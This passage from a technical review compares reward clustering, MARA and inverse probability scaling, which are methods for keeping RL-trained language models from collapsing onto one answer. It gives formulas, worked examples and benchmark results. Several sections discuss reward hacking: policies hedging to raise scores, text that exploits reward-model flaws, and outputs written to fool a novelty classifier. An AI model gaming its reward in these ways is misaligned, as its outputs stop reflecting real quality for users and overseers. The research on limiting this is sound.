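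The remaining argument is that models share favourites on some prompts, which independent quirks would be unlikely to produce. Raters' preference for familiar text could explain this agreement, but so could similar pretraining data, since Fortier and colleagues found that a model with no reward training already favoured the river. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on text written by other models as possible causes. If models have been learning from one another's output, the shared favourites could still be accidental, because one widely copied model could have passed its quirk on to the rest.

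## Making near-ties count as ties

If small score differences decide which of several good answers the policy favors, removing those differences should help it keep producing the others. Reward clustering does this by giving similar scores the same value. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) goes further by changing the distribution that training aims for, as does inverse probability scaling, which gives less credit to answers that the policy already produces often. Each method targets a different part of the process, so its results are evidence about how much that part matters.

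### Grouping scores into clusters

Viswanathan and colleagues apply reward clustering to each group of responses during training, without retraining the reward model:

1. Score each response four times with Monte Carlo dropout, and take the standard deviation σ of the four scores.
2. For each pair of responses, estimate the probability that their scores differ by less than Δ. If the errors follow a bell curve and the scores are m apart, this is Φ((Δ − m)/s) − Φ((−Δ − m)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²).
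3. Merge the responses into clusters, closest first, and stop before any cluster would contain a pair whose probability is not above p*.
4. Rank the clusters by mean score, and give every response its cluster's rank as a reward.

The third step uses complete linkage, which means that every pair in a cluster has to pass the test, not just neighbouring pairs.

With the researchers' settings of Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8, and assuming that σ is 1 for every response, two responses can share a cluster if their scores are less than about 8.8 apart. The procedure then divides seven of the Wimbledon answers into two clusters based on Skywork V1's scores. The upper cluster contains Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh, who each earn a reward of 2. The lower cluster, with a reward of 1, contains the champions Cabal and Farah as well as Sock and Hingis, who won nothing that year.

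Clustering removes the 6.9-point gap between Djokovic and Hsieh, which didn't reflect any difference in quality. But it leaves two correct answers a full level below the other three, and the policy can no longer learn that Cabal is a better answer than Sock.

### Near-ties on either side of a boundary

Hsieh and Cabal are 7.2 points apart, close enough to pass the test as a pair. They still end up in different clusters, because a cluster with both of them and Hingis would span 13.7.

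The problem is clearest when scores are evenly spread. Suppose eight equally good answers score 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 14. With the same settings, clustering puts the first four in one cluster and the last four in another. The answers scoring 0 and 6 now tie, while those scoring 6 and 8 are one level apart.

Standard-deviation normalization then gives the upper four an advantage of +1 and the lower four −1. With the raw scores, the answers at 6 and 8 would have advantages of −0.22 and +0.22, so clustering makes the gap between their advantages more than four times as large. Skipping the division by the standard deviation doesn't solve this, because neighbouring clusters always have rewards exactly 1 apart. If a gap of 1 persisted throughout training, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 would favour the higher answer by e^100 to 1.

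The gap won't always persist, because each group of responses is clustered separately, and two answers separated by a boundary in one group may share a cluster in the next. But whenever they are in different clusters, the answer with the higher score normally gets the higher reward. For pairs like this, clustering makes the pushes toward the higher-scoring answer less frequent, but they don't cancel out.

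The method works best when all the good answers fit in one cluster. If the eight scores had spanned 8 points instead of 14, every response would have earned the same reward, so every advantage would have been zero.

### The price in accuracy

On the "Ties" part of *RewardBench 2*, clustering raised specificity for all four reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues tested, and lowered discriminative ability:

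| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

The last column falls so far because a prompt fails if even one wrong answer is in the same cluster as a correct one.

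The gains for the two Skywork models are modest, and the gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain. In an appendix that varies the number of dropout passes, Skywork V1 has a specificity of 43.6% with four passes, barely above the 42.4% for its raw scores. Using three or twelve passes made almost no difference, which suggests that the dropout estimate matters less than the choice of Δ. Averaging the four scores without clustering them did not improve specificity for any reward model.

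Rounding also throws away real differences. If one cover letter is slightly better than another and both fall in the same cluster, the policy isn't trained to prefer the better one. If all the responses in a group fall in one cluster, the policy learns nothing from that group. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that this could slow learning and lower the best performance a model reaches. But they argue that variation in scores helps only when it comes from differences in quality, and that their training runs kept the benefits of the reward models while limiting the harm.

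### Training on clustered scores

The first of those runs used the reward model that had learned to prefer hedging from 20% of its training pairs, and a second version with a 10% share. The researchers trained three policies in each setting.

With raw scores, correctness declined even in the 10% version, though without runaway hedging. With clustered scores, the policies hedged less and kept following instructions. On the casino riddle, the policy had settled on an answer by step 64 and still gave it at step 112. A simpler remedy, clipping the most extreme scores, worked well in the 10% version but very badly in the 20% version.

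This fits how the method is meant to work. If hedging raises a score by less than the tolerance, a hedged answer and a confident one usually earn the same reward when both are correct. A larger bonus would put the two answers in different clusters, and the hedged one would keep its higher reward.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts, half from real chats and half from sets of mathematics and instruction-following tasks. They used four ordinary reward models and two KL penalties, with three seeds per setting, and tested the trained models on two mathematics benchmarks and one benchmark for following precise instructions. This gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. The researchers count clustering as better in ten, where it led by more than one standard deviation. They report no significant losses, because the error ranges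 overlapped wherever clustering scored lower. If clustering had no effect, clear gains and clear losses should be about equally common, so the overall pattern favours clustering.

The averages hide some failures, though. These are the scores on MATH, where the model scored 47.2 before training:

| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw → clustered | β = 0.05, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
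| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

The largest gains came with ArmoRM, where training on raw scores had badly damaged the model. Even with clustering, both ArmoRM results and one GRM result were below the starting score. With Skywork V2, clustering lowered the score at both penalties. The 2.3-point drop at β = 0.01 was larger than the standard deviation of either set of runs, though their error ranges overlapped. The fall to 33.4 at β = 0.05 came from one failed run, in which the policy answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The fall doesn't count as significant only because that run raised the standard deviation to 28.3.

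Clustering made training about 15% slower. All the runs used the same base model and the same algorithm, GRPO, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to others.

These experiments are good evidence that clustering can limit reward hacking, but none of them measured how many distinct answers the policies gave. The researchers counted hedging words and correct answers, and nearly every mathematics question has only one correct answer. The results therefore don't show whether a policy trained this way would name a maple as well as an oak.

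Clustering will probably succeed only partly. Even perfect clustering would only turn a near-tie into an exact tie, and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between exactly tied answers. Ordinary gradient updates can make those odds more uneven while the policy still makes mistakes.

### Making good answers equally probable

GX-Chen and colleagues designed MARA to change the optimum. It needs a threshold τ that separates good responses from the rest, and then works like this:

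1. Among the sampled responses that score at least τ, choose the one with the highest probability under the reference model. Call this the anchor, z.
2. Replace the score of every response y above the threshold with r(z) + β × log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).
3. Leave the scores below the threshold unchanged, and train as usual.

The rarer a good response is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. To see why the bonus is exactly the right size, put the new score into the formula for the optimal policy:

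π_ref(y) × exp(new score/β) = π_ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β).

The response's own reference probability cancels out, so the right-hand side is the same for every response above the threshold. The optimal policy therefore produces each of them with equal probability.

Suppose the reference model answers Miso 64% of the time, Pepper 16% and "Cat" 20%, and the reward model scores them 2.00, 1.99 and 1.00. At β = 0.01, the ordinary optimum favours Miso over Pepper by 11 to 1. With a threshold of 1.5, MARA uses Miso as the anchor and raises Pepper's score to 2.00 + 0.01 × log 4, or about 2.014, which makes the two names equally common. Pepper's original score only matters for passing the threshold, so MARA removes the effect of the 0.01 score difference as well as the reference model's preference for Miso.

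The proof covers the usual reverse KL penalty. With forward KL, the same bonus is slightly too large. If the reference model gives two good names 80% and 20% of the time, the bonus changes the split to 46% and 54%.

### Results with MARA

The clearest test was the random-number task, where ordinary training had nearly always collapsed onto one number. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still used the required format. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the improvement came from correcting the odds between exact ties, which rounding would not have done.

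The researchers also tried MARA in their chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. These are the results on NoveltyBench's open-ended prompts:

| Training method | Distinct answers in ten | Difference in meaning | Score from a second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
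| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The reverse KL version is not clearly better than RLOO, the algorithm it modifies, given standard errors of about 0.25 on the number of distinct answers. The forward KL version produced 0.74 more distinct answers than RLOO, about twice the standard error of the difference. Neither version's answers differed in meaning as much, on average, as the original model's. The second reward model, which was not used in training, scored both versions higher than GRPO and RLOO, so there is no sign that the variety lowered quality. Ordinary training had removed few distinct answers here, which left little for MARA to recover.

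The threshold is harder to set for chat than for a task with a known reward of 1 or 0. GX-Chen and colleagues used an upper percentile of the scores in each batch. A percentile always leaves some responses below it, even when all are equally good. If the threshold were set to admit the top quarter of a group of eight good answers, two would qualify and the other six would keep their original scores.

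MARA also equalizes probability across complete texts rather than across ideas. If 900 phrasings of the river metaphor and 100 phrasings of the candle metaphor pass the threshold, the optimal policy will use the river metaphor nine times as often.

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that MARA effectively weakens the KL penalty for high-scoring responses, which creates another risk. The penalty normally discourages text that is very improbable under the reference model, including strange text that exploits a flaw in the reward model. With MARA, such text gets a larger bonus than ordinary text if it scores above the threshold.

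The small bonuses don't work well with standard-deviation normalization either. If a group contained only Miso and Pepper, dividing by the standard deviation would make Pepper's bonus of 0.014 count as much as a large reward difference, and the policy could learn to answer Pepper almost every time. The chat runs avoided this because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### Dividing by popularity

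Inverse probability scaling works on the update. An ordinary gradient update reinforces an answer in proportion to how often the policy gives it. Sinha and colleagues cancel that factor by dividing each reward by the answer's share of the group:

scaled reward = reward / max(share of the group, ε).

The floor ε prevents extremely large rewards for very rare answers. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

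The earlier group had four Misos, two Peppers and two "Cats", with a reward of 1 for each good name and 0 for "Cat". Miso makes up half the group, so the scaling raises each copy's reward to 2, while each Pepper now gets 4. The group's mean is 2, so before any division by the spread, each Miso has an advantage of 0, each Pepper +2 and each "Cat" −2. Only Pepper now gets a positive push, whereas ordinary GRPO gave Miso twice Pepper's total push.

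For a policy with one logit per answer and exact gradients, the log-ratio of two answers changes at the rate

(r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) × R,

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers. If two rewards are equal, only the second term remains, and it always favours the less common answer. The policy settles when each answer's probability is its share of the total reward, r_i/R. If Miso and Pepper were the only answers and earned 2.00 and 1.99, the policy would give them 50.1% and 49.9% of the time. A small gap in reward stays a small gap in probability.

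Inverse probability scaling applies a much stronger correction than MARA. When two tied names have probabilities of 80% and 20% and each earns a reward of 1, it moves the log-odds towards an even split at a rate of 1.2. MARA relies on the KL penalty to do this, and at β = 0.01 the rate is only 0.0044. Inverse probability scaling should therefore have a visible effect in a short run, while MARA may be too slow to have one.

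### Results on puzzles and molecules

The main evidence comes from the puzzles in a benchmark called HypoSpace, where the scaling raised Gemma 3 4B's coverage of the valid solutions to between 44% and 90%. Depending on the type of puzzle, the model must find causal graphs that fit a set of observations, block structures that match a view from above, or logical expressions that fit some inputs and outputs.

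The result for causal graphs depends on the settings. Ordinary GRPO found 16.0% of the solutions, and the scaled version found these shares:

| Group size | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| 16 | 41.0% | 33.1% | 43.9% |
| 32 | 32.1% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 39.1% | 42.2% |

The reported 44% is the best of these 15 results. Every setting beat ordinary GRPO, but groups of four barely did, and results did not improve steadily with group size. Results also depend on the base model. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same scaling with correct labels and recovered 28% of the block structures with Qwen3-1.7B and 55% with Qwen3-8B, compared with the 90% that Sinha and colleagues reported for Gemma.

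Sinha and colleagues also trained a model that writes molecules as text, with a reward for properties useful in a drug. In one task, it produced 7,371 different molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, a different training method. In a stricter task, the counts were 1,478 and 1. Because they didn't compare it with GRPO without the scaling, the gain could come partly from the change of algorithm.

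### From fixed answers to free text

In HypoSpace, a program can check whether two answers are the same, but in free text almost every response is a unique string. If all eight responses in a group differ, each has a share of 1/8, so the method multiplies every reward by eight. Standard-deviation normalization then cancels the multiplication, leaving ordinary GRPO.

Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026), in *MIPS*, describe the same problem for any large set of outcomes. If an answer with a probability of 1% appears in a group of eight, it has only a 7% chance of appearing again among the other seven, so its share of the group is a poor guide to how common it is. In their grid-world experiments, frequency-based scaling matched the intended distribution on small grids but got worse as the grids grew. Larger groups delayed the decline but did not prevent it. In a separate molecule-assembly task, GRPO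 produced essentially one molecule per run, and the scaling increased variety only modestly.

Dividing by the probability of the exact text, which a language model can compute, corrects for the probability of one phrasing rather than that of the idea. Sandhu and colleagues tested the equivalent shortcut on a grid where many paths lead to the same square. When they divided by the probability of the path taken, the distance between the policy's distribution and the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.91. When they trained a second model to estimate how likely each path was given its destination, and used it to recover the probability of the destination, the distance was 0.06.

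For language, that second model would have to estimate how likely a wording is given the idea it expresses. Sandhu and colleagues did not test language models. Their method also assumes that each path leads to one outcome, which is less clear for a poem than for a square on a grid.

The more practical option is to sort responses into semantic classes and use each class's share. Li and colleagues took a similar approach by rewarding differences in meaning, which more than doubled the number of distinct answers when they left out standard-deviation normalization. Rewarding rarity can therefore work in free text, at least with a milder formula than inverse probability scaling. In a group of eight responses, their novelty factor is 1 for an idea that appears once and 0.57 for one that appears four times, whereas inverse probability scaling would multiply the same rewards by 8 and 2.

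Classification errors do more harm under the stronger formula. Suppose seven of eight responses use a river and the classifier mistakes one for a new idea. That response earns 8, while each of the other six earns 1.33. A policy could learn to write river metaphors that fool the classifier instead of finding new images.

The method also assumes that rewards are never negative, but reward model scores can be. Skywork V1 gives Djokovic −1.3 and Strýcová −1.7. If Djokovic appears four times in a group of eight and Strýcová once, the scaled rewards are −2.6 and −13.6, so the method penalizes the rarer answer more. Adding a constant to make all the scores positive avoids this, but the choice of constant affects how often the policy gives bad answers.

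### What each method does to the same prompt

The cat names show how these methods differ. The reference model gives Miso, Pepper and "Cat" 64%, 16% and 20% of the time, their scores are 2.00, 1.99 and 1.00, and β is 0.01. If training ran to its end point, the policy would answer as follows (the rows for inverse probability scaling leave out the small effect of the KL penalty):

| Method | Miso | Pepper | "Cat" |
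|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| clustering, with the good names together | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| MARA, threshold 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| inverse probability scaling, raw scores | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| inverse probability scaling, 1 above 1.5 and 0 below | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Clustering removes the effect of the 0.01 gap but leaves the reference model's 4-to-1 preference for Miso. The other methods remove both. However, inverse probability scaling gives a bad answer a substantial share unless the answer's reward is close to zero, so rewards from a reward model need a threshold or other rounding first.

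Methods that make rare answers more likely also make rare mistakes more likely. Suppose the reference model produces a nonsense name 0.1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2.00. Its share at the end point would still be about 0.1% with clustering, but a third with MARA or with inverse probability scaling and a threshold. Training can reinforce the name only after the policy samples it, which happens in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, but from then on these last two methods favour the name because it is rare.

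*MS-TTRL* addresses this problem for puzzles without answer labels. Zhang and colleagues have the language model check each distinct answer several times. An answer that passes nearly every check gets extra reward for being rare. A doubtful answer gets a reward equal to its pass rate, and a rejected one gets nothing. On HypoSpace with Qwen3-8B, the method recovered between 48% and 62% of the solutions, close to the results of inverse probability scaling with correct labels. On a mathematics benchmark, however, it recovered 44%, compared with 68% for scaling with correct labels, and did worse than the model before training.
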